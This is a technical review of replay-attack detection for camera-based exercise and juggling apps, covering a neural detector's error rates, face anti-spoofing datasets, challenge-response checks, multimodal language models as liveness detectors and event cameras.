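The replay detector examines only the player's head. YOLO has already located the head, so the check adds little computation, and the head is usually visible even when the legs are out of the picture. Huszár and Adhikarla also hoped that a head-based detector would work for activities without a ball. They made the box large enough to include a good deal of background and shrank the crop to 64 × 64 pixels.

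Cropping a frame before shrinking it keeps more fine detail than shrinking the whole frame to the same size, although some moiré can still disappear. But the crop usually leaves out the edge of the display, which a person would probably notice first.

The basic network is a much smaller relative of VGG16, a well-known image classifier. It has four layers of filters that respond to local patterns, followed by layers that combine the responses into two scores, one for "genuine" and one for "spoofed". The layer sizes in the paper imply about 540,000 adjustable weights, compared with some 138 million in VGG16. Huszár and Adhikarla built four detectors from it:

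- The single-frame version classifies one head image at a time.
- The five-frame version stacks five consecutive head images and feeds them to the network together, so that its first filters can respond to changes between them.
- The two-frame version takes two head images 15 frames apart. Each goes through its own set of filters before the network merges the results.
- The three-crop ensemble uses one frame but examines it with three networks. One receives the whole head image, another its lower half and the third its central quarter. The detector combines their answers using their probabilities and a majority vote.

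The crops in the ensemble address particular mistakes. Huszár and Adhikarla observed that glossy background surfaces, spectacles, face masks and densely striped clothes could mislead the detector. The lower-half crop avoids most errors caused by glasses and caps, and the central crop avoids the background.

All four versions run the detector three times on each clip, 15 frames apart, and take the majority result. The single-frame version and the ensemble, for example, examine frames 1, 16 and 31. They then give a new decision every 15 frames, or twice a second at 30 frames a second.

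The ensemble takes about 4 milliseconds per frame on an iPhone 8, released in 2017. Running it on every fifteenth frame would use less than 1% of the available time, leaving the rest for the game.

### Error rates on eight new players

Huszár and Adhikarla held out the videos of eight players from training and tested the detectors on them. They did not adjust the threshold at which each network labels a clip a replay. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen replay gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen live clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

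| Detector | APCER | BPCER | HTER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 9.9% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 0.962 |
| Five stacked frames | 36.4% | 1.7% | 19.1% | 0.861 |
| Two frames, 15 apart | 3.2% | 45.6% | 24.4% | 0.870 |
| Three-crop ensemble | 8.9% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 0.985 |

The ensemble had the lowest average error, but nearly all of its advantage over the single-frame version came from halving the share of live clips that were wrongly rejected. The share of replays that got through barely changed. The study doesn't show that the choice of crops caused the improvement, because combining several networks often reduces errors even when they all receive the same picture, and Huszár and Adhikarla did not test such an ensemble.

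The paper does not state how many clips were tested, but its percentages, given to four decimal places, narrow down the possible counts. The ensemble's error rates of 8.9109% on replays and 6.1151% on live clips correspond to 9 errors out of 101 and 17 out of 278. The true counts must be these or multiples of them. If they are these, the ensemble caught just one more replay than the single-frame version, and a 95% confidence interval for its APCER would run from about 5% to 16%. The real uncertainty is larger because the clips came from only eight people.

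The other percentages do not fit the same totals. For instance, the five-frame version's APCER matches 39 out of 107, and the two-frame version's matches 3 out of 94. Huszár and Adhikarla apparently scored the versions on slightly different sets of clips, which makes small differences between the versions' scores even less meaningful.

An average over clips can also hide large differences between players. Each of the eight players would have contributed about 35 of the 278 live clips. The 17 false alarms could be spread evenly, at about two per player, in which case the detector would annoy everyone slightly. Or they could nearly all come from one player with a shiny wall behind him, which would make the game almost unplayable for one user in eight. Even if the detector had accepted all eight honest players without a false alarm, the true share of players it would wrongly reject could still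 be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

The missed replays could also have all come from one monitor. If each of the three monitors supplied a third of the replays, that monitor's APCER would then be 27%. The paper doesn't break down the results by player or monitor.

The test replays came from the same three monitors as the training replays. The test therefore measures how well the system handles new players but not new displays, and a cheat would probably use a different display. The test may overstate performance even on new players. Huszár and Adhikarla describe YOLO's training set as the whole collection of 38 players, which would include the eight in the test, so YOLO may have cropped their heads more accurately than it would crop a stranger's.

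A BPCER of 6.1% is too high for a game that acts on every alarm. A one-minute performance at 30 frames a second produces 118 decisions, so an honest player would set off about seven alarms on average. If 1% of clips were replays, only about 13% of the alarms would be correct. The game could instead flag a performance only when most of its clips look like replays. That would prevent false alarms from scattered errors, but not from a background that causes errors throughout the performance. In the paper's design, the system reports an attack to the operator on any positive detection, and the experiments do not test whole performances.

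### Why more frames did not help

Both multi-frame networks did worse than the single-frame approach, even though comparing frames would be expected to help. All four detectors use some information over time, since each decision is a vote across three moments. Only the attempt to make the network itself learn from changes between frames failed.

Huszár and Adhikarla offer explanations that they did not test. They suggest that five consecutive frames may not always contain a pattern their network can characterise. They hypothesise that the two-frame version learned features of the player's movement instead of traces of the display.

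The way the replays were made supports the explanation about movement. Every replay copies a live video, so the player moves the same way in both. Movement therefore cannot separate the two classes, but a network with only 30 training players may still find accidental patterns in it that don't hold for new players. Giving the two-frame version the same frame twice could test this. If its errors fell, movement would be the likely cause.

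Changes in the crop's position could also have contributed. YOLO draws a new box around the head in every frame, and the software resizes the cropped image, so a given pixel may show an eye in one frame and an eyebrow in the next. A faint ripple from the display would shift in the same irregular way. Huszár and Adhikarla do not discuss this possibility.

One version missed over a third of the replays and the other rejected nearly half of the honest clips, but they separated the two classes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.861 and 0.870. The default threshold was too lenient for the first and too strict for the second. A better threshold for each would have balanced its errors, but neither version would have matched the single-frame version, whose AUC was 0.962.

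The result may not hold for other methods either, as the comparison with older texture descriptors shows.

### Comparison with texture descriptors

A texture descriptor summarises the fine pattern of a picture without training a network. Local binary patterns (LBP), the best-known type, compare each pixel with its eight neighbours and record which are brighter as a code. The counts of these codes describe the texture. The display's pixels and the extra blur should give a refilmed picture a different texture from a live one. Statistical binary patterns (SBP) apply the same idea to local averages and variances. Both also have versions that include time by looking for patterns in slices cut through a stack of 20 frames.

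Huszár and Adhikarla trained a standard classifier on each of the four descriptors, using their own training images, and tested it on the same eight players.

| Descriptor | APCER | BPCER | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 40.6% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| LBP with time | 27.3% | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| SBP | 3.2% | 45.6% | 24.4% |
| SBP with time | 15.4% | 79.0% | 47.2% |

The figures for SBP are identical to those of the two-frame network to the fourth decimal place. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The paper discusses the two-frame network's high BPCER in its text, which suggests that the SBP row is the wrong one. If so, the paper doesn't show how well SBP performed or whether adding time made it worse. With LBP, adding time reduced the average error by more than ten percentage points.

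All of these descriptors did far worse than the ensemble, and two were close to guessing. Huszár and Adhikarla compare this with earlier findings that simple texture methods fail on datasets they weren't trained on. But the training and test images here came from the same collection, so the comparison doesn't quite fit. On one widely used set of face videos, the texture methods they list had average errors between 0.8% and 15.5% when training and testing both used that set. The descriptors may have done poorly on juggling because moving players and changing backgrounds are much harder for them than faces at close range. The researchers may also have put less effort into tuning the methods they were competing against.

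### Compressed video and face videos

A game may send its video to a server for analysis, which requires heavy compression if the connection is slow. To test the effect, Huszár and Adhikarla compressed a recorded video to four bitrates and ran the ensemble on each version.

| Bitrate | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1,500 kbps | 0.942 |
| 1,000 kbps | 0.947 |
| 500 kbps | 0.946 |
| 300 kbps | 0.933 |

If the video was full HD at 30 frames a second, 300 kbps leaves only about one bit for every 200 pixels. It is surprising that the AUC barely changed. The result is encouraging for games that rely on a server, but the evidence is limited because the test apparently used a single recording. The paper reports no APCER or BPCER for this test, so a fixed threshold might work less well on compressed video than the AUC suggests. All four AUC values are below the 0.985 of the main test, but the footage was different,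 so compression is not necessarily the reason.

Huszár and Adhikarla also tested the ensemble on replay attacks from two public collections of face videos, the study's only test on footage from outside its own collection. In REPLAY-MOBILE, recorded in full HD with a tablet and a phone, the detector missed 5.5% of attacks (APCER) and rejected 13.8% of genuine clips (BPCER), an average error of 9.6%. It caught a larger share of replays than it had in the juggling videos.

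In CASIA Face AntiSpoofing, whose replays were shown on an iPad, the APCER rose to 27.1% and the BPCER to 16.0%, an average of 21.6%. Huszár and Adhikarla hypothesize that the collection's low resolution of 640 × 480 pixels caused the increase, since they had trained the ensemble on crops from full-HD frames. The people, cameras and display were also new to the ensemble, and the test cannot separate their effects from that of resolution. Huszár and Adhikarla argue that low resolution matters less today because current cameras can record in full HD, but a better camera would not solve the problem if the unfamiliar display caused the errors.

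### What the network may have detected

The study does not isolate which trace of the display the network used at 64 × 64 pixels. It could have been moiré, blur, a change in colour, uneven brightness, the second camera or a mixture of these. Which trace it used affects how well the detector will perform on a new display. A detector that relies on moiré may miss replays on a display with very fine pixels, and one that has learned the colours of three particular monitors may miss replays on almost any other.

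During training, Huszár and Adhikarla varied the brightness and contrast of the images and added noise. Live and replayed images both came in lighter and darker versions, so the network is unlikely to have relied on overall brightness alone to tell them apart. The compression test suggests that it used a fairly coarse cue, such as colour or blur, because a fine ripple would hardly survive at 300 kbps.

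The detector fails when the camera turns more than 15 degrees around its line of sight. This suggests that it relies on moiré stripes, because such a turn changes their direction and spacing but has little effect on colour or blur. But the turn also tilts the face, and the replays in the training set came from cameras held almost upright, so the detector may fail because it wasn't trained on tilted heads.

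Further tests could have separated these explanations. Huszár and Adhikarla could have removed the colour from all the clips, or blurred the live and replayed ones equally, and checked how much the errors rose. Refilming the monitors with several cameras and leaving one camera's footage out of training would have shown whether the network had learned the camera instead of the display.

### Distance, tilt and other failures

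Huszár and Adhikarla openly list several conditions in which the detector fails or becomes unreliable, but they give no error rates for them.

| Condition | Their explanation |
|---|---|
| Player outside the range of 0.5 to 2.5 metres | The head box no longer fits and takes in more background |
| Camera turned more than 15 degrees around its line of sight | The training replays came from nearly upright cameras |
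| Face turned completely away | The training images showed at least one eye, or a face covered by the ball |
| More than one light source | None |

The detector misses replays in the first three conditions and has trouble finding them when there are several light sources. These failures are more serious than extra false alarms because the person who might want to cheat also sets up the phone and the room. Having more than one light source is also normal, since many living rooms have two lamps and a floodlit pitch has several.

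An app could refuse to score a performance outside the tested range. The motion sensor can measure the phone's tilt, and the apparent size of the player's head gives a rough idea of distance. These checks would be easy to add, but refusing everyone with two lamps would exclude many honest players. The distance check also relies on apparent size, so the detector cannot distinguish a small figure on a nearby screen from a person far away.

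These gaps matter only if the recogniser still works there. If it cannot count touches at three metres, a replay that shows the player at that distance earns nothing. SQILLER's recogniser might fail together with the replay detector, since both depend on YOLO, which Huszár and Adhikarla set up for players between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away. They say that YOLO may still find the player outside this range, but with lower probability.

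Other recognisers work well beyond that limit. Oliosi, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Smartphone Camera Positioning on Artificial Intelligence Pose Estimation Accuracy*, tested an exercise counter on 44 students, half doing squats and half push-ups. They tested only live exercise, not replays. Phones stood on the floor at three angles and four distances, up to 360 cm. The counter found 17 body points in each frame, classified the posture as up, down or something else, and added a repetition whenever the postures followed the right order.

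The table shows the share of trials, each of about five repetitions, that the counter got exactly right. (The paper also defines this figure as the percentage of repetitions counted correctly, but the spread of the results fits only a right-or-wrong score for each trial.)

| Exercise and camera angle | 90 cm | 180 cm | 200 cm | 360 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squats, front | 86.4% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
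| Squats, diagonal | 45.5% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Squats, side | 0% | 28.6% | 36.4% | 23.8% |
| Push-ups, front | 36.8% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Push-ups, diagonal | 85.7% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 55.0% |
| Push-ups, side | 68.4% | 77.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% |

At 360 cm, more than a metre beyond the replay detector's limit, the counter still got 91% of the diagonal squat trials exactly right, with an average error of less than a tenth of a repetition. If a developer added the juggling detector to this counter without changing it, users could earn full credit at distances where the replay check did not work. Those distances would differ between exercises. At 360 cm, the counter was right in only a fifth of trials for push-ups filmed from the front, so an attacker would gain little from that position.

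The replay detector's limited range is less of a problem for honest users. Oliosi and colleagues recommend placing the phone 180 to 200 cm away, at a diagonal or frontal angle, which is well within that range. An app that enforced this position would count more accurately and keep recordings within the detector's range.

The need for a visible face may be harder to meet. Someone doing push-ups looks at the floor, so a camera in front of him may capture mainly the top of his head. Huszár states in his 2022 article that the method, at that stage of the research, works only where the face is fully or partly visible. This also limits the uses the 2021 study proposes beyond games, which include surveillance cameras, border control and military sites. People walk past surveillance cameras with their backs turned, often more than 2.5 metres away, and such places normally have several lights.

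### A later study with more players

Huszár and Adhikarla expanded the project in *Securing Phygital Gameplay* (*IEEE Access*, 2024), with a collection of 600 juggling players and replays filmed from "a wide range of display devices". Their new model reached an accuracy of about 95%. They also compared several base networks, measured the detector's time and memory use, and tested it on several public collections of face videos, where they report consistent performance. The abstract links to the collection on the website of FITEQ, the international teqball federation, so other groups may be able to check the results this time.

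The 2024 collection has nearly 16 times as many players as the 2021 study, which addresses one of the main objections to that study. Its wider choice of displays may address another. It is unclear from the abstract, however, whether the players and displays used for testing were absent from the training set. Having many displays in the collection helps a network handle variety, but only a test on displays that were not in the training set can show whether the network has learned something that displays have in common.

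This also makes it hard to tell how much the detector improved. The 2021 ensemble's average error of 7.5% corresponds to 92.5% accuracy on equal numbers of live and replayed clips, with new players and familiar monitors. The 95% accuracy reported in 2024 comes from a different network and different data. The 600 players and many displays should make the test harder, but it may have been easier if some of the test players or displays also appeared in the training set. The abstract does not give separate rates for missed replays and false alarms either, so it is unclear how often the new detector would flag an honest player as cheating.

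## Face verification and what carries over to moving bodies

Face verification compares a face on camera with a stored picture of the person the user claims to be. Phones use it to unlock, and banks use it to open accounts remotely. Since 2012, researchers have published several collections of live and replayed face videos, so they can train a replay detector on one collection and test it on another with different displays, cameras and rooms. No such set of collections appears to exist for activity recognition, and none of the experiments below tested an activity recogniser.

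### The Replay-Attack database

The Replay-Attack database, which the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland released in 2012, contains 1,300 videos of 50 people. Of these, 300 show a live person and 1,000 show attacks that use either printed photographs or a screen displaying photographs or videos. The videos are only 320 × 240 pixels. The database is divided into three parts, and no person appears in more than one. Researchers train on the first part, choose a threshold on the second and report the half total error rate (HTER) on the third.

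The first published method, which used local binary patterns, had an HTER of 17.17%. *Use of a Capsule Network to Detect Fake Images and Videos* (Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen, 2019) lists later results that fall unevenly to 0.43% in 2017, and the paper's own network classified every frame correctly. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (Khan, 2026) lists eight methods with an HTER of 0.00%, including its own.

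These results did not solve the problem of replays. Different people appear in training and testing, but the displays, cameras and rooms are the same. A network can therefore score perfectly on the test set by using any difference between live and attack videos that holds throughout the collection, such as the tint of one tablet or the noise of one camera, without learning to recognise displays in general. The networks of Nguyen and colleagues and of Khan also received the central square of the frame instead of a cropped face, so they could have learned the background too.

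The database is also small and old. Even if a detector correctly accepted all 300 live videos, its true BPCER could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, and higher if errors cluster by person. A full-HD frame has 27 times as many pixels as a frame from one of these videos, and phone displays have changed greatly since 2012.

### Tests on unfamiliar collections

Khan tested a small network, designed to run on phones, on five collections:

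| Collection | People | Live videos | Attack videos | Attacks | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack (2012) | 50 | 300 | 1,000 | Photographs and replays | 0.00% |
| Replay-Mobile (2016) | 40 | 550 | 640 | Printed photographs and replays | 0.00% |
| OULU-NPU (2017) | 55 | 990 | 3,960 | Prints from two printers, replays on two displays | 0.44% |
| ROSE-Youtu (2018) | 20 | 1,000 | 2,350 | Replays, printed photographs and paper masks | 0.82% |
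| SiW-Mv2 (2022) | 600 | 785 | 915 | 14 types, including replays and silicone masks | 3.11% |

Errors rose with the variety of the attacks. Khan covered five datasets but never trained on one and tested on another. The HTERs also combine replays with prints and masks, so they don't show how many replays got through.

*Interpretable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) compares earlier methods in a harder test. Each detector trains on three collections and is then scored on a fourth. The four are Replay-Attack, OULU-NPU, MSU-MFSD, which has prints and replays on a phone and a tablet, and CASIA-FASD, which has replays, bent photographs and photographs with holes cut in them. The table shows the HTER on the collection left out of training, for four of the methods:

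| Method | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGHV (2022) | 9.17% | 12.47% | 16.29% | 13.58% | 12.88% |
| DiVT-M (2023) | 2.86% | 8.67% | 3.71% | 13.06% | 7.08% |
| GAC-FAS (2024) | 5.00% | 8.20% | 4.29% | 8.60% | 6.52% |
| FLIP (2023) | 4.95% | 0.54% | 4.25% | 2.31% | 3.01% |

Detectors again made errors on Replay-Attack when they were tested on it without having trained on it. FGHV did about as badly in this test as the first method had in 2012. FLIP, which starts from the image-text model CLIP, did much better, so the problem has become smaller. But if 1% of sessions were attacks, and FLIP missed 3% of attacks and flagged 3% of genuine sessions, only about one alarm in four would be correct.

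FLIP's average may also be optimistic for a new product. Researchers have used the same four collections for years, and they tend to keep the design choices that do well on them. None of the four is newer than 2017. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which compares 15 pretrained networks, still describes unfamiliar environments as a challenge.

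A cross-dataset test changes the people, displays, cameras and rooms at once, so it cannot show which change caused the errors. *Recapture Detection to Fight Deep Identity Theft* (Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay, 2022) came closer to isolating the display. It used mostly still pictures of everyday objects, shown on a screen and photographed again. A moiré detector was about 95% accurate on pictures from liquid-crystal displays (LCDs). It caught no more than a third of those from an OLED display, which has pixels that emit their own light and is used in many current phones.

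Trabelsi and colleagues then trained a network on 25,000 pictures, half of them refilmed from a single OLED laptop with two phones. Its accuracy was 91.9% on other OLED displays and 74.3% on an LCD monitor. The drop of almost 18 percentage points suggests that the method depends on the type of screen, although they conclude that it does not. Some of the drop could come from other differences between the test sets. This result is the most relevant warning for the 2021 juggling detector, which was trained on three monitors. Khan's comparison also gives the 2024 juggling detector an HTER of 36.88% on Replay-Attack and 4.62% on Replay-Mobile, so its performance is less consistent than its developers report.

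Someone who can tamper with a replay detector's training data can plant a hidden weakness in the detector. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) cites research that did this to video recognition models.

### Texture, colour and image quality

Before neural networks became standard, researchers designed detectors to find specific traces of a print or display. These older detectors are usually less accurate, but they make it easier to judge which traces would also appear when the camera films a whole body.

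Günay Yılmaz, Turhal and Nabiyev's 2023 texture method is a version of local binary patterns that compares blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. In Khan's comparison, its HTER on Replay-Attack is 6.98%, less than half that of the 2012 method.

Skin colours look different on a display or in print than they do on a real face. Detectors often separate brightness from colour before they look for these differences, because changes in lighting affect brightness most. Shu, Tang and Huang's 2021 method combines colour and texture. On OULU-NPU it missed 11.3% of attacks and rejected 8.4% of live videos, an average error rate of 9.9%.

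Image-quality methods measure general damage to the picture, such as blur, noise and lost detail. Chang and Yeh's 2022 method measures quality at several scales and has an HTER of 5.38% on Replay-Attack. *Deep convolutional neural networks for face and iris presentation attack detection* (Safaa El-Din, Moustafa and Mahdi, 2020) says that refilmed faces tend to be blurrier than live ones, so they contain less fine detail, but that detection based on this difference may fail when the copy is very good.

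Extra sharpness can also be a sign of an attack. Khan found that the filters the network creates for each picture emphasised fine detail more strongly for attacks than for live faces, and attributes the difference to reflections and printing marks. A detector that treated every sharp picture as live could therefore miss some attacks.

All three error rates come from training and testing on the same collection. Safaa El-Din and colleagues warn that hand-designed texture methods can become dramatically less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Video of a moving body also shows clothes, grass, walls and equipment, each with its own texture and colour. It is easier to judge whether skin looks wrong than whether an unknown shirt does. Image-quality cues depend less on the subject, but fast movement and distance blur live videos too.

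### Motion on a display

The contents of a display can also move in ways that a real scene does not. If someone holds a phone in front of the lens, small hand movements shift the recorded person and background together, whereas in a live scene the person moves against a fixed background. Safaa El-Din and colleagues rate methods that look for such movements as very effective against replays. These methods should also work on a replayed push-up, because they depend on the flatness of the display and not on the face. But they would detect little if the display were a monitor standing on a desk, which someone cheating in an exercise app can use.

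Li, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Replayed Video Attack Detection Based on Motion Blur Analysis*, use the motion blur of an LCD to detect replayed video. Anything that moves during a camera's exposure leaves a smear. A live object moves smoothly, but a display shows a series of still pictures, and its liquid crystals take time to change from one to the next, so the smear looks different.

Suppose a bright spot on a player's sleeve crosses the picture at 1,000 pixels a second, and the camera exposes each frame for 1/30 of a second. If the camera films the player live, the spot leaves one continuous smear about 33 pixels long. Now suppose the camera instead films a display replaying, at the same size, a clip recorded at 60 frames a second with each frame exposed for 1/100 of a second. Each frame of the clip contains a 10-pixel smear and stays still on the display for 1/60 of a second, and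 the next frame shows the smear about 17 pixels further on. The camera's exposure covers two of these frames, so it records two short smears with a gap of about 7 pixels between them.

On a real LCD, the slow change between pictures would fill part of this gap, and the exposure would rarely line up exactly with the pictures. Li and colleagues therefore use one part of their detector to track how the strength of the blur varies over time and another to measure its width, rather than looking for a gap. They report that the method significantly outperformed earlier ones on Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU and generalised very well.

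This trace may be more useful for activity recognition than for faces, because a kicking leg smears far more than a blinking eye. No published study appears to have tested it on whole bodies. The juggling detector would gain little from it because it examines only the head, which moves much less than the legs. A detector would also have to separate the effect of the display from the speed of the movement, and the two-frame juggling network may have failed because it learned the movement rather than the display's effect. OLED pixels change much faster than liquid crystals, so a detector trained on LCD smears might miss replays on OLED screens.

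### Challenge and response

A system can also request an action that an existing recording is unlikely to contain. Safaa El-Din and colleagues give the examples of blinking the right eye, rotating the head clockwise and looking towards a given point. This check, called challenge and response, is itself activity recognition, because the system has to detect whether the user performed the requested action. Its action recogniser can accept a replay as easily as any other recogniser, so the protection comes from the attacker not knowing the request in advance.

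Suppose a system chooses three actions at random from a list of eight and allows repeats. There are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so a fixed recording of three actions has a one in 512 chance of matching. If the system correctly recognises each action 95% of the time, an honest user passes all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). Allowing a second attempt with a new sequence would raise this to 98%, if errors are independent, and would roughly double the recording's chance to one in 256. Requiring more actions makes a lucky match less likely but causes more false rejections.

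Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues write that ordinary video attacks rarely succeed against systems that use challenge-response or check the appearance of the face. A clip produced on demand, however, can show whatever the system requests. According to Trabelsi and colleagues, software that changes a person's face in real time lets an impostor perform all the usual actions of a remote identity check. They did not test this, but it follows from how the software works, since the impostor makes the movements himself and the software changes only his appearance. A system that requests actions from a short list is also weak, because an attacker could have a recording of each one ready.

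In an exercise app, a user may be able to answer the challenge himself and then switch to a recording. A student could raise his left arm when asked and then show the camera a recording of push-ups. An impostor cannot do this in face verification, because the system would notice the wrong face when he answered the challenge. To prevent the switch, an exercise app would have to issue the challenge at an unpredictable moment during the exercise. A juggling game, for example, could ask for the next touch with the left knee. The app would also have to check that the player and the scene stay the same before and after the request. Apparently nobody has published a test of such a check in an exercise app.

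Challenges are impractical in passive surveillance because people walking past a camera have not agreed to follow instructions, and when a corridor is empty, no one is there to respond. A car could prompt its driver to glance at a mirror, but frequent prompts would be distracting.

### Multimodal language models as replay detectors

A multimodal language model takes pictures as well as text, so a developer can ask it whether a face is live without first training a detector. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *SHIELD* with GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model for pictures at the time, and an early version of Google's Gemini. They asked each model six differently worded questions about a picture of a replayed face. Gemini got all six wrong. GPT-4V got one right and four wrong, and refused to answer the other.

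The models improved only a little when they were first shown another replayed face as an example. Gemini then answered two of the six questions correctly, while GPT-4V was right once, wrong once and refused four times. In its one correct answer, GPT-4V pointed to an arrow-like object. Gemini, asked the same question, pointed to a white object on the lips. Both marks were reflections on the screen, but neither model identified them as reflections. After seeing an example, the models did better at picking the real face out of several pictures. These results come from individual pictures and models that are now obsolete, so they illustrate the difficulty but give no error rate.

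Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, ran a much larger test of 16 openly available models on 31,198 pictures from the four collections in the cross-dataset table. Each model had to score every picture from 0 for an attack to 1 for a live face. They chose each threshold on separate pictures and report the average of the two error rates, so guessing would give about 50%.

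The best model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, had an average error of 31.1%, and several others did no better than guessing. InternVL3-8B came second with 31.3%, but its error was 9.2% on CASIA-FASD and 47.3% on Replay-Attack. A developer who had tested it only on CASIA-FASD would have greatly overestimated its reliability. Every model had an error of at least 38% on Replay-Attack, where specialised detectors trained on that collection make no errors.

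The same models were better at spotting morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. InternVL3-8B had an average error of 19.4% on them. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues infer that general-purpose models can detect traces of blending more easily than traces of refilming.

They also trained a small classifier on four of the models. It received no picture, only the scores that the model gave to 40 ways of writing "yes" or "no" when asked whether the face was live. The table shows the average errors:

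| Model | Trained classifier, same collection | Trained classifier, other collections | No training, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 16.2% | 36.0% | 33.4% |
| FaceLLM-8B | 20.9% | 34.8% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 20.0% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| Ovis1.5-Llama3-8B | 24.9% | 47.4% | 44.6% |

Training helped greatly on the collection that supplied the training pictures. On other collections, three of the four models did slightly worse than they had without training. In the last column, the threshold still came from a different collection. So even a classifier with only 40 input numbers can overfit to one set of displays and cameras.

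Adjusting more of the network appears to work better. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report leading cross-dataset results for versions they fine-tuned, that is, trained further from an existing model on live and attack pictures. In *MS-MFAD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about half of a set of 16,000 examples covering 16 types of attack. The annotations mark moiré and odd lighting in replays, so the models learn to give evidence for their answers. Yu, Li and colleagues report 40% to 50% fewer errors on familiar data, but this relative figure does not show how many errors remain.

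People working in the field rated the evidence in the model's explanations 4.57 out of 5. An explanation would help an exercise app's operator review an alarm before accusing a student. It could also mislead the operator, since a model may identify a real trace but explain it wrongly, as GPT-4V and Gemini did.

The 16 models had between 2 and 13 billion parameters, and none was a large commercial model, so the strongest current models may do considerably better. Each request also contained only one picture, so these tests do not show whether a model given a video would use cues such as a shaking display or unusual motion blur.

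### Distance, pose, cooperation and light

Someone unlocking a phone with his face holds it at arm's length or closer, while someone exercising has to stand far enough away for the camera to see his body. A face that is 600 pixels wide at 40 centimetres is only 96 pixels wide at 2.5 metres, and it covers 39 times fewer pixels. Khan measured the effect of resolution by shrinking the pictures in ROSE-Youtu:

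| Input size in pixels | HTER |
|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 0.61% |
| 256 × 256 | 0.82% |
| 128 × 128 | 1.64% |
| 64 × 64 | 7.70% |

The juggling detector uses 64 × 64 pixels, so some of its errors may come from the small input rather than the players' movement. The comparison is rough because Khan shrank most of the frame, while the juggling detector shrinks only the area around the head. A detector for activity recognition could avoid part of the problem by using areas beyond the head, since the recorded floor and wall also contain traces of the display.

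Face verification also usually works with a frontal face, which software can align so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. A network can then learn how light normally falls on a nose or a cheek. Khan's heat maps show that the eyes, the lips and the edges of masks most affected the network's decisions. The body of a person doing squats or push-ups has no such fixed layout, and the face may not be visible. A detector trained on faces might therefore fail to detect a replayed squat, even if the display left the same traces.

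Some face systems look for a pulse in slight changes of skin colour. Khan notes that this method is sensitive to movement, lighting and video quality, and often needs a long recording. Exercise makes the movement, lighting and video quality worse, but not the recording length. A pulse is also better evidence against a mask than against a replay, since a good recording of a living person can contain the same colour changes.

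An honest user of face verification will look into the camera, hold still and try again if the check fails. Designers of exercise apps can expect some of this cooperation, but a user cannot hold still while juggling. Designers of surveillance systems cannot expect any cooperation. In face verification, an attacker has to get past both the replay detector and the comparison with the stored face. Many exercise apps do not check who is exercising, so the replay detector is their only defence.

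Lighting is another, smaller difference. Face verification often takes place indoors, with the face close enough for the phone's screen to light it. The face collections include some variety in lighting, and Replay-Attack has both controlled and changing light, but they contain no setting like a football pitch, where a player can move from sun into shade within one clip. The juggling detector already had trouble with more than one light source.

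Moiré, altered colours and LCD smear come from the display and the second camera, so they can appear whatever the recording shows. Knowing where to look for them therefore carries over from face verification better than the trained detectors or their error rates do. To measure how well a replay detector for activity recognition generalises, researchers would have to train it on one collection of live and replayed activities and test it on another from an independent group, with different people, displays, cameras and rooms. Apparently nobody has published such a second collection.

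## An event camera that detects a display by its timing

A screen shows a series of still pictures instead of a live person's continuous movement. An ordinary video camera loses most of this difference because it takes only about 30 pictures a second and adds up all the light that arrives during each exposure. An event camera records when the light changes, so it could detect a replay from timing alone. A group in Argentina and Chile tested this on replayed faces in 2026. Nobody appears to have tested it on activity recognition, but researchers have often recorded monitors with event cameras to create training data, and those recordings show what a display's timing looks like.

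### How an event camera works

An event camera takes no full frames. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, whenever its brightness has changed by a set proportion since its last event. The event contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026) gives the condition as:

*L*(*x*, *y*, *t*ₖ) − *L*(*x*, *y*, *t*ₖ₋₁) = *p*ₖ*C*

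Here *L* is the logarithm of the brightness at the pixel (*x*, *y*), *tₖ* is the time of the new event, and *t*ₖ₋₁ is the time of the pixel's previous event. *C* is the threshold, and *pₖ* is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. Because of the logarithm, a 10% change has the same effect in shade as in sunlight. *Focus Is All You Need* (2019) gives 10% to 15% as an example threshold. At 10%, a pixel sends seven events while its brightness doubles, since 1.1⁷ is 1.95 and 1.1⁸ is 2.14.

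The timestamps typically have a resolution of about one microsecond. A pixel facing a motionless wall sends almost no events, while pixels along the edge of a moving arm send many. Recognition software usually collects events from a short period into a grid that a neural network can process.

### Live movement and a display at 50 frames per second

Suppose the brightness at three pixels rises steadily at different speeds, and the threshold is 10%. The first pixel takes 4 milliseconds to rise by 10%, the second 13 and the third 27. Someone then records the scene at 50 frames per second and plays it on a screen that changes its picture every 20 milliseconds. The table shows when each pixel would send events during the first 80 milliseconds, assuming the screen changes instantly.

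| Time to rise by 10% | Events from the live scene | Events from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | Every 4 ms | Five each at 20, 40, 60 and 80 ms |
| 13 ms | 13, 26, 39, 52, 65 and 78 ms | One at 20, two at 40, one at 60, two at 80 ms |
| 27 ms | 27 and 54 ms | One at 40, one at 60 ms |

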